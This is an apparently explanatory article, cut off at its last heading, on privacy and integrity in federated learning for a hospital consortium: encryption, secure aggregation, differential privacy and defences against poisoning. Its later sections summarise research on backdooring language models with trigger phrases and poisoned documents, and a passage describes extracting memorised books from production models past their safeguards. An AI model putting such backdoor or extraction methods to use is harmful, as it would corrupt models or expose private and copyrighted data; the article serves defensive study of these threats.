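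How well encryption hides an update from the server depends mainly on who holds the key. In the standard method, as IBM describes it, the participants agree on one shared private key. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* describes a similar system for hospitals, in which a setup tool distributes the keys and the server has none. With a shared key, any hospital can decrypt any update it obtains, and a server operator who gets the key from one hospital can read all 20 hospitals' updates. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) criticises shared keys for this reason.

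The alternative is to split the key. The hospitals generate it jointly and each keeps one share. Decryption needs a minimum number of shares, so one dishonest or hacked hospital can't decrypt updates alone. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation* describes joint key generation and decryption as too resource-intensive for large-scale use, but 20 well-connected institutions could manage it. They would also have to check that the server is asking them to decrypt a sum and not one hospital's update.

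Encryption makes the messages much larger. NVIDIA's default settings use the CKKS scheme with a ring degree of 8,192, so one ciphertext can hold 4,096 numbers, and the hospitals' 10 million weights would need 2,442 ciphertexts. Each ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients. The settings list three moduli, but the software reserves one for operations on keys, so it stores each coefficient as two 8-byte numbers. A ciphertext therefore takes 2 × 8,192 × 2 × 8 = 262,144 bytes, and an update takes about 640 megabytes instead of 40 unencrypted. Over 100 rounds, each hospital would upload 64 gigabytes instead of 4, and the server would receive 1,280 gigabytes instead of 80.

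This sixteenfold increase is close to what NVIDIA measured with a model that outlines the spleen in CT scans. Encryption increased the size of the model's updates from 19 to 283 megabytes but did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. NVIDIA also tried encrypting only some of the layers.

| Encrypted part | Message size | Added training time with 2, 4 and 8 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 MB | – |
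| Three key layers | 43 MB | 5.0%, 1.2%, 0.3% |
| All convolutional layers | 272 MB | 19.2%, 17.6%, 22.1% |
| Whole model | 283 MB | 20.1%, 15.7%, 20.1% |

The participants and the server ran on the same machine in these tests, so the results leave out most of the time needed to send larger messages. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the hospitals' encrypted update would take 51 seconds to upload instead of about 3. Whether IBM's encrypted version runs about as fast as the ordinary one, as IBM claims, therefore depends on the network and on how long local training takes.

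Encrypting only three layers adds little overhead because the others are left unencrypted, where the server can read them. Encrypting so few layers is a weak basis for a privacy claim, since attackers have recovered text from small adapters alone. An auditor would need to test attacks on the readable layers of the particular model.

Hybrid encryption reduces the upload by having each participant encrypt its update with an ordinary compact cipher. The server then converts the result into homomorphic ciphertexts without seeing the contents. Nguyen, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Privacy-Centric Approach* with three participants and a digit-recognition model. Each participant uploaded about 1 megabyte, while the homomorphically encrypted average that the server returned was 16.8 megabytes. The server needed about 40 seconds per participant for a model with only about 25,000 weights,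 so a model with 10 million would take far more computation. The design also relies on a trusted dealer to create everyone's keys, and a dishonest dealer could read every update.

A third option is to use several servers. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) has each participant add noise to its update and split the result into random-looking parts, one per server. For example, a value of 7 could be split into 50, 80 and 77, which add up to 207, or 7 modulo 100. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and only the combined totals reveal the noisy sum. If all the servers collude, they can recover each participant's update, but only with the noise included. The hospitals would need to find server operators who are independent of one another.

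### How a malicious server can defeat a correct protocol

Security proofs for secure aggregation assume that an attacker cannot influence what honest participants feed into the protocol. But in federated learning, participants compute their updates from a model the server sends them, so the server can influence every update. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how to exploit this. With 20 hospitals, the server sends one the real model and the other 19 a version altered so that its gradient is zero on any data. Those 19 updates are then zero, so the sum equals the remaining hospital's update. The attack works with any number of participants and would succeed even if the aggregation protocol were perfect.

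Their other attack is harder to notice because it affects only a few weights, perhaps two out of millions. The server alters the target's model so that these weights have a non-zero gradient only if the training batch has a chosen property, such as containing a particular record. It also makes everyone else's gradient for these weights zero. The rest of the update looks normal, but the server can tell from the summed gradients for those few weights whether the target's batch has the property.

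Hospitals can check whether they all received the same model by each computing a short hash of their copy, signing it and sharing it with the others to compare. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends this kind of consistency check. The hospitals can also build the check into the masks by mixing the hash into each seed. If two hospitals had different models, their masks would not cancel, and the server would receive a meaningless sum.

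Matching fingerprints do not prove that the server left the model unaltered, because it can send the same altered model to everyone. If it puts a fully connected layer at the front and only one patient across all 20 hospitals activates a certain output, the division described earlier recovers that patient's record from the summed gradient. Pasquini and colleagues consider this type of attack less practical, because the server has to change the model's structure and know something about how the data is distributed.

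A public record of the models makes such changes easier to catch. The server would add the hash of each round's model to an append-only log, and the hospitals could check their copies against it. The hospitals could also agree on the structure and starting weights, then calculate each new model from the previous one and the published sum. The server would no longer choose the model, though it could still publish a false sum. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-message protocol that makes the sum verifiable.

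A server can also group one real participant with fake ones and subtract the fake updates from the sum, as it could subtract those of conspiring hospitals. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that this can work even when participants add noise. The attack targets distributed differential privacy, in which each participant adds only a small part of the noise and relies on the others for the rest, which the fake participants leave out. The paper concludes that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

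The threshold of 14 hospitals therefore helps only if the hospitals know that the others are real. Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public registry in which each participant can register a key only for itself. Their earlier version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), had no such registry because phones cannot easily authenticate one another. It accepted that a malicious server could interfere with the first key exchange, and suggested that outsiders audit that small part of the code. Twenty hospitals can verify one another's keys when they sign their contract, and can refuse to send an update unless at least 14 verified hospitals take part. By contrast, a phone user often has to trust one company for the app, the server and the list of participants.

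### What the sum still reveals

Even a correctly computed sum can expose a participant. In a simple text model, the sum shows that at least one participant typed a certain word, but not who typed it. If the word is a rare surname, the server may be able to guess who did.

The server can learn more by comparing sums from several rounds. Suppose the three parties' values add up to 15 in one round and, with party 3 absent, 8 in the next. If the other two parties' values have stayed about the same, party 3's value was about 7. Real updates change from round to round, so the server gets only an estimate, but it can improve the estimate by combining many rounds with different participants. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes how a server that follows the protocol can do this. Estimating only the features relevant to what the server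 wanted to learn worked better than reconstructing each participant's whole update.

Changes in participation make this possible, so the hospitals are safer if all 20 join every round. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on the same condition for a group of pharmaceutical companies. If all of them took part every time, a company could still find out that a particular sample had been used in training, but not which competitor had used it. The paper considers the remaining risk acceptable when legal controls are also in place. That reasoning suits trade secrets better than medical records, because exposure can harm a patient whichever hospital used her record.

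The finished model carries the same risk. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) applies secure aggregation to data from several medical institutions, and notes that secure aggregation does not limit what the published result reveals about a donor. Although that result is a set of common patterns in the data rather than a predictive model, an attacker can still attempt membership inference, because donors' samples tend to fit the patterns more closely than other people's do. NVIDIA warns that a model trained on encrypted updates may have memorised private information, and suggests adding differential privacy.

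## Limiting what the trained model reveals about individuals

Secure aggregation hides the updates, but anyone who can query the finished model can still attempt membership inference. An attacker can also try to make a language model repeat passages of its training text.

### Membership inference

Researchers usually evaluate a membership attack by its AUC. *TRAP* (2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

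The strongest attacks compare the target with reference models that the attacker trains with and without the record in question. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when training used each text once. Repetition made the attack more effective. Training a model with 44 million weights twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The hospitals train on the same records in each of 100 rounds, so results for single-pass training offer them little reassurance.

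*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data and up to 32 billion weights. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Some earlier studies reported about 0.8, but they often took the training texts from before a cut-off date and the other texts from after it. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a classifier can then tell the two sets apart without querying the model. Shi and colleagues matched the sets by wording and, where they could, by date and quality. When they deliberately mismatched the sets, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

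*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models trained on health records, warns that low average leakage can conceal leakage concentrated in a few patients. Removing names may not protect them, because a sequence of diagnoses and treatments can itself be distinctive. Correct predictions are also hard to interpret, since the model may have memorised a patient's record or only learned how doctors usually treat the disease. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) therefore judges a leak by how much the attacker must already know and how much more the model reveals. A model that reveals an HIV diagnosis to someone who knows only a patient's age and home town is more dangerous than one that reveals it only to someone who already has the patient's full history.

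### Verbatim memorisation

Large language models can memorise very long texts. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books. Commercial safeguards do not always prevent users from extracting memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained 76.8% of one novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, although most of their experiments yielded 10% or less.

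A model may also produce a training passage simply because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the largest OLMo 2 model continue Wikipedia passages and counted how often the next ten tokens were exactly right. The model succeeded on 7.5% of passages from its training data and on about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore prediction. The researchers recommend testing outside passages first, and claiming memorisation only when a training passage scores higher than nearly all of them.

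Failing that test doesn't prove that the model has forgotten a passage. Tests that require an exact match can miss copies with a few changed words, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found. Hayes and colleagues saw no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so an auditor needs to test for both. Even if both tests find nothing, a better attack may succeed later.

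### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every possible attack. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data, and let A be a training program that uses random numbers. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

One person's data can therefore make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is 1.1 for an epsilon of 0.1, 7.4 for 2, and about 200 for 5.3. This limits membership inference. With an epsilon of 2, an attack that wrongly names 1% of outsiders as members can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of real members.

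Delta should be well below 1 divided by the number of people in the dataset. A program that published each patient's full record with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would satisfy the definition with a delta of 10⁻⁵, but with 100,000 patients it would expose one of them on average.

The limit still holds however the model is used later. Once the hospitals have released a differentially private model, people can query it indefinitely without using more of the budget. If the hospitals instead kept an ordinary model and added noise to each answer, every query would use some of the budget.

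### Clipping, noise and the budget

The standard training method is DP-SGD. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a general form. The program first clips each contribution, which is a list of numbers, so that its norm is at most C. The norm is the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares. For example, (3, 4) has a norm of 5, so with C = 1 the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). After clipping, adding or removing one contribution changes the sum of all contributions by at most C.

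The program then adds Gaussian noise to each number in the sum, with a standard deviation of zC, where z is the noise multiplier. It divides the noisy sum by the number of contributions and uses the result to update the weights.

Each round uses up some of the privacy budget. A convenient measure is rho, which is 1/(2z²) per round and simply adds up over the rounds. A standard formula converts the total to epsilon:

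ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Training for 100 rounds with a noise multiplier of 10 gives ρ = 100/(2 × 10²) = 0.5. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, epsilon is 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 11.5), or about 5.3. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 4.4 for the same training, so two epsilons are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

Epsilon can also make the protection look weaker than it is, because a factor of 200 sounds like almost no protection. With this particular noise, an attack that wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 9% of members, and no attack can have an AUC above 0.76. These limits apply even if the attacker knows every other record.

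### Why hospitals should protect patients, not themselves

The hospitals have to decide whose contribution to clip. Suppose they protect whole hospitals, so that nobody can tell whether a given hospital took part. Each hospital clips its update to a norm of at most C, and the noise on the sum is 10C per weight. Averaging over the 20 hospitals reduces the noise to 0.5C per weight. Across 10 million weights, that noise has a norm of 0.5C × √10,000,000, or about 1,580C. The average update has a norm of at most C, so the model would learn almost nothing.

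With 6,500 participants, the same noise would have a norm of only about 4.9C. Training can still work because random noise partly cancels over many rounds, while useful updates tend to point in similar directions. After 100 rounds, the accumulated noise would be about 49C, and the updates could add up to as much as 100C. With 20 hospitals, the accumulated noise would be about 15,800C after the same number of rounds.

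The hospitals should therefore protect each patient. In each round, every hospital calculates a gradient for each of its 5,000 records, clips each to C and adds them up. Secure aggregation combines the 20 sums, and the institute divides the noisy total by 100,000. The noise now has a norm of about 0.32C. The total rho is still 0.5, but it now limits what the model reveals about one patient. At a delta of 10⁻⁷, which suits 100,000 patients better, epsilon is about 6.2.

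This design takes only one shared step per round instead of 100 local ones, so the model may need more rounds, and each round would then need more noise to stay within the privacy budget. The design also requires each patient to contribute to the sum only once. If a woman has records at two hospitals, they can change the sum by 2C, which quadruples her rho to 2 and raises her epsilon to about 13. The hospitals would need to find duplicates or add more noise.

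They also have to decide who adds the noise. If the institute does, it sees the exact sum first. To avoid this, each hospital can add noise of about 2.2C per weight to its own sum before masking it, and the 20 shares combine to 10C. Six hospitals that conspire with the server could subtract their own shares, leaving only 8.4C. Raising each share to 2.7C would keep the remaining noise at about 10C. Hospitals that trust nobody else could each add the full 10C, which would raise the noise norm to about 1.4C.

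Patient-level privacy does not hide facts about a hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high complication rate, so the hospitals may also need a contract that forbids members from trying to infer such facts.

### Correlated noise

DP-SGD adds independent noise in each round, and the accumulated noise in the weights grows with the square root of the number of rounds. DP-FTRL, which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses correlated noise that partly cancels from one round to the next.

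The original version groups rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds one noise value to each block's total. The first 100 rounds consist of blocks of 64, 32 and 4, so the weights contain three noise values instead of 100. But each update can belong to seven overlapping blocks, so each noise value must be √7, or about 2.6, times as large to give the same privacy. If each participant joins only once, the accumulated noise after 100 rounds is √3 × √7, or about 4.6 units, compared with 10 for independent noise.

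The advantage depends on people joining only a few rounds. In the hospital example, every patient contributes to every round and so affects every block. For the same privacy, the block method would leave about 75% more noise in the final weights than adding independent noise would.

Independent noise works better when the server can choose a small random batch for each round, because the uncertainty about who took part adds privacy. Random selection is difficult with phones, which join when they happen to be charging. Correlated noise suits them better, and Google uses it for its phone keyboard.

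### The cost for language models

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 to 778 million weights at many noise levels to predict the best use of a given amount of computing power. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. A smaller model leaves more computing power for larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise.

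With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, training beyond about 10²⁰ operations improves the model little unless the designers add data from more people or accept a larger epsilon. The researchers estimate that training a billion-weight model efficiently could take data from a billion people with an epsilon of about 10. This estimate goes beyond the sizes they tested and applies to training from scratch, not fine-tuning.

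Google then trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, entirely with differential privacy. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 text sequences. The table compares its percentage scores on three standard tests with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Model | Easy science questions | Choosing how a text continues | Trivia |
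|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma performs roughly like models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not fully explain why it performs worse than Gemma 3, because it also uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe. In a test with about a million training samples, Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

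VaultGemma's epsilon is at most 2 and its delta at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but these limits apply to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. The training mixture can contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. With seven copies, the guaranteed epsilon for that document could be as high as 14, with a larger delta. Someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages has much weaker protection.

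Noise can also make a model state more false facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on new Wikipedia articles. In the texts it then wrote about AI, 37.7% of claims were correct without noise, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training with an epsilon of 8 brought no measurable gain. The noisy models often predicted text better by the usual statistical measure even when they got more facts wrong, so developers who check only that measure could miss the problem.

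### Small groups

Critics object that noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. The noise is the same size whether 50 or 50,000 patients have a disease, but 50 patients contribute far less to the sum. Clipping can make this worse, because models tend to make large errors on unusual patients, and those errors produce the large gradients that clipping shrinks most. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that differential privacy widened the gap in a gender classifier's accuracy between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces.

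Ramesh and colleagues found something similar for facts, which had to recur several times in the training data before a noisy model learned them. This is partly unavoidable, because a training program that must not depend much on any one patient can't learn a pattern that only one patient shows, even if the pattern is medically important. Better tuning can't change this, but recruiting more patients with the rare disease would help. The hospitals should measure accuracy separately for each group before release, because a model with good average accuracy could still fail children or patients with rare diseases.

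### Encrypted training with noise only at the end

DP-SGD adds noise in every round because its privacy calculation assumes that an attacker may see every intermediate model. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* proposes encrypting the whole training process so that nobody sees those models, and adding noise only to the final one.

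The experiment used handwriting samples from 100 people, five of whom contributed in each of 500 rounds. The researchers compared encrypted training with a method in which each participant added noise to every update. Both methods had the same amount of noise on each model they revealed. Encrypted training reached a test loss, or average error on new samples, of 1.09, compared with 2.37 for noise alone. Its estimated epsilon was also lower, at 4.32 compared with 7.26.

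These epsilons are estimates, not proven limits. The researchers simulated membership attacks, counted the errors and calculated which epsilon would best explain the results. A stronger attack could raise the estimate. They also don't describe any clipping, and without a maximum contribution the noise gives no formal guarantee, so the hospitals could not tell patients that taking part multiplies their risk by at most e^4.32.

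The researchers also only simulated the encryption, because real encryption would have made the experiment's 4,000 training runs impractical. They cite a report that training a single image model under encryption took up to a week. They also assume that the server adding the noise does not conspire with participants, since it could tell them what to subtract. Their variant in which all participants contribute noise avoids this risk but protects each person less. The method could suit hospitals that need a more accurate model and can wait for it, but for now they would have to give up a provable guarantee.

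### Judging a privacy claim

NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, SP 800-226, say that epsilon can't be interpreted without knowing the protected unit. An epsilon of 2 gives very different protection depending on whether that unit is a text sequence, a patient or a hospital. The guidelines also stress that the guarantee depends on correct software and on who can access the raw data.

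Some privacy claims come without a stated privacy budget. In *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques*, Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller (2026) alternate noisy rounds with encrypted ones and measure how often four known attacks succeed. They acknowledge that they set no epsilon. Their results help compare defences against those attacks, but don't limit what a new attack could recover.

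An auditor should also ask how else the designers used the data. If the hospitals train 20 versions with different settings and keep the one that works best on patient records, a cautious calculation includes the privacy loss from all 20. Rho rises from 0.5 to 10, and epsilon at a delta of 10⁻⁷ rises from about 6 to 35. The hospitals can avoid this increase by using public data to choose the settings. Fine-tuning a model under differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning data, so the model may still repeat private details from its original training. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for the purpose.

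*JAX-Privacy* also warns that differentially private training is difficult to program correctly and to audit, because clipping, sampling, noise and accounting must all be consistent with one another. A membership attack is a useful check on the software, because if it identifies clearly more members than the stated privacy budget allows, either the program or the calculation is wrong. The auditor still has to read the code if the attack fails, since errors may remain.

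## Stopping participants from corrupting the model

Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect patients' privacy, but neither checks that a hospital's contribution is honest. In the differentially private design, each hospital clips its own patients' gradients. A hospital that wants to corrupt the model can skip the clipping, and the masks used in secure aggregation stop the server from noticing.

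### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

A dishonest hospital can poison the data, by training correctly on falsified records, or poison the model directly, by sending whatever numbers it likes. Data poisoning usually does less damage because the falsified records affect the model only through the normal training program. However, more people can do it, since a clerk who edits diagnoses needs no access to the training software.

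Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, point out that the server eventually detects general damage to the model because its accuracy does not improve. A backdoor is harder to detect, and the inputs that activate it need not contain an artificial trigger. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, made an image model classify green cars as birds without reducing its accuracy on its main task. A backdoored medical model might rate every patient who takes a certain drug as low-risk.

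Plain averaging is vulnerable because it sets no limit on how far one contribution can move the result. Each hospital's update is divided by twenty, but a hospital can cancel that division by sending numbers twenty times as large. This works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and partly cancel each other out. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one participant attacking in a single round could raise the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, though the rate gradually fell as the others kept training. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, attackers who manipulated updates needed to control only 8 participants to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 400 for attackers who falsified data.

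### Rules that resist outliers

The server can replace the mean with a rule that gives extreme values less influence. Suppose five hospitals send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 20 for one weight. The mean is 4.8, although four of the five values are close to 1.

Norm clipping, also used in differentially private training, can limit the size of each participant's whole update before the server averages the updates. In this one-weight example, a maximum norm of 2 reduces the update of 20 to 2, and the average becomes 1.2.

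To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values for each weight separately and takes the middle one, here 1.0. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops an equal number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03. The number dropped at each end should be at least the number of attackers.

Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced, compares whole updates. ("Byzantine" participants are those who may send anything at all.) *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out the procedure for n participants, of whom f may be attackers:

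1. The server calculates the squared distance between each pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score by adding up the distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

With five hospitals and one attacker, each score adds the squared distances to two neighbours. A hospital that sent 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, and the one that sent 20 scores 18.9² + 19², or about 718. Krum therefore returns 1.0. It requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so 20 hospitals could tolerate up to eight attackers. Multi-Krum, a variant, selects several updates this way and averages them.

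These rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on an image task with 1,000 participants whose data differed.

| Rule | Result for the five values | Accuracy on the image task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.8 | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1.2 | 86.6% |
| Median | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 86.6% |
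| Krum | 1.0 | 46.9% |

Krum's poor result is unsurprising, since it learns from only one participant in each round. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%.

### Where the rules fail

The median and the trimmed mean would also discard the 20 if it came from an honest children's hospital. The numbers alone don't show whether a hospital has unusual patients or is lying about them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this problem is built into federated learning, because its purpose is to learn from varied data. The server therefore has to accept updates that differ a lot, which can let an attacker blend in.

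A rule can also exclude every false value and still give the wrong answer. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest participant but moves the weight in the wrong direction. This can happen whenever honest participants disagree about the direction.

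Krum has a different weakness. It favours updates that lie close together, so attackers who coordinate can submit a tight cluster of small, harmful updates. *Fall of Empires* proves that this can defeat Krum, although the proof assumes attackers who know all the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their own attack more effective.

Several newer rules compare each update with a benchmark that the server calculates from its own validation data. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) criticises the reliance on server-held data as a strong assumption. The institute would need its own patient records, and the hospitals adopted federated learning so that it would not need any.

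### How much poison it takes

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that researchers had exaggerated the threat. Published attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants. For Google's keyboard, which had about a billion installations, that would mean controlling up to 250 million phones. When 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, accuracy on the image task fell by only 1.5 percentage points under plain averaging. With a robust aggregation rule, attacks by 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

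The study found plain averaging less robust when attackers manipulated the updates directly. On a handwriting task, 0.01% of participants were enough to reduce accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%. The study covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors.

For groups of up to a hundred organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They considered model poisoning unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, but they did not measure how secure hospitals are. In a group of twenty hospitals, malware at one would give an attacker control of 5% of the participants, far more than the percentages tested for phones.

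Percentages can also be misleading for backdoors. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack failed with 100 of these documents, but 250 were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

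The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

The 250 figure doesn't apply directly to the hospitals, because Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place. In federated averaging, the other participants' updates dilute a backdoor that comes from poisoned data alone. But the result undermines the idea that a larger data set is automatically safer. If the hospitals fine-tuned a language model on 100,000 notes, 250 poisoned notes would be only 5% of one hospital's share.

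Results from 2026 are inconclusive. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested a framework for banks and healthcare in which up to 35% of participants were attackers. When attackers made up less than about 20%, accuracy stayed close to normal under both plain averaging and the trimmed mean. At 35%, accuracy under plain averaging had fallen to 32%. Accuracy under the trimmed mean declined more slowly until the share of attackers approached 30%, the level it was set to tolerate. Differential privacy weakened the trimmed mean's protection because its noise spreads out the honest updates, making false ones harder to separate from them.

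*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) regards a backdoor attack that suddenly replaces a nearly finished model as less realistic than one that slowly poisons the model over many rounds. It also says that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues. The hospitals can't count on the backdoor fading if the attack comes in the last round.

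### Proofs about hidden updates

The server has to examine individual updates to apply any of these rules, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect a false update nor trace it to its sender.

One solution is for each hospital to prove that its hidden update is within agreed limits. *RoFL* adds such proofs to masking:

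1. The hospital computes a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment hides the number but prevents the hospital from later claiming that it was a different one.
2. The hospital produces a zero-knowledge proof that each number lies within a fixed range, or that the norm of the whole update is below a maximum.
3. The server checks the proofs against the commitments. It can also add the commitments together without opening them, which ties the proofs to the sum it recovers.

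In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a limit on the norm of each update stopped a single participant from planting a backdoor in one round, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. However, the server has to abandon the round if it finds an invalid update. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues object in *EIFFeL* (2021) that an attacker could then block training by submitting an invalid update every time. A group of twenty hospitals could expel the attacker, but this would be harder in a service with millions of anonymous phones.

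*EIFFeL* removes invalid updates and continues with the rest. Each participant splits its update and a proof that the update is valid into secret shares, then sends one share of each to every other participant. The others check the proof together without seeing the update. Any group larger than the number of attackers has enough shares to check the proof, so the server can use the overlap between groups to correct false answers. The participants then add only their shares of valid updates, and the server reconstructs the sum.

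Besides a size limit, this method can enforce any check that the designers can write as additions and multiplications with public settings. With 100 participants, 10 of them attackers, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds. But each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. A share takes up at least as much space as the number it hides, so each of the 20 hospitals would upload at least 760 megabytes per round instead of 40.

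*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduced the size of the proofs. A participant needs less than 80 seconds of computation for an update of 250,000 numbers. If that time grows in proportion to the size of the update, the hospitals' 10 million weights would take up to 53 minutes per round, or about 89 hours over 100 rounds. One version of ACORN only detects cheating, while another also removes the cheaters' updates but needs more exchanges with the server.

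*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs only three exchanges, compared with 9 to 13 for that second version of ACORN. Based on a simulation of 1,000 participants, it estimated that a round would take 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 for ACORN. Most of the difference was time spent waiting for slow participants. The hospitals have reliable connections, so they would gain little from this, and *Armadillo* requires additional proofs. Its participants needed about 15 seconds of computation for roughly 16,000 numbers. At that rate, 10 million would take about two and a half hours per round on one processor thread, and the upload would grow to more than 320 megabytes. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and left large ones out of scope.

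They also assume an honest-but-curious server. Earlier work, including *RoFL* and the detecting version of ACORN, claimed privacy against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues say no formal proof covers those systems with their input checks included. An auditor who reads "secure against a malicious server" should therefore ask whether the proof covers the whole protocol or only the masking.

### What a limit cannot catch

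If every update has a maximum norm of C, one of 20 hospitals can move the average by at most C/20 per round, or 5C over 100 rounds. This has little effect where the other 19 hospitals' updates move the model in the opposite direction. But those updates may hardly affect a backdoor that concerns patients the other hospitals rarely see.

Lycklama and colleagues found that a suitable limit prevented an attacker from making the model read ordinary sevens as ones, with hardly any loss of accuracy on other digits. Limits were much less effective when the attacker targeted only European-style sevens, which few participants had in their data. The equivalent in the hospital example would be a rare disease that only the dishonest hospital treats.

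A size limit also can't detect false records, because a hospital that trains correctly on falsified diagnoses produces an update of normal size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) says that participants can prove more than size, including that they carried out a training step correctly. In practice, designers keep the statements to be proved simple because the participants have to compute the proofs. Even a proof of correct training wouldn't detect the falsified diagnoses, because it doesn't check whether the training data is true.

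### Robust rules on hidden numbers

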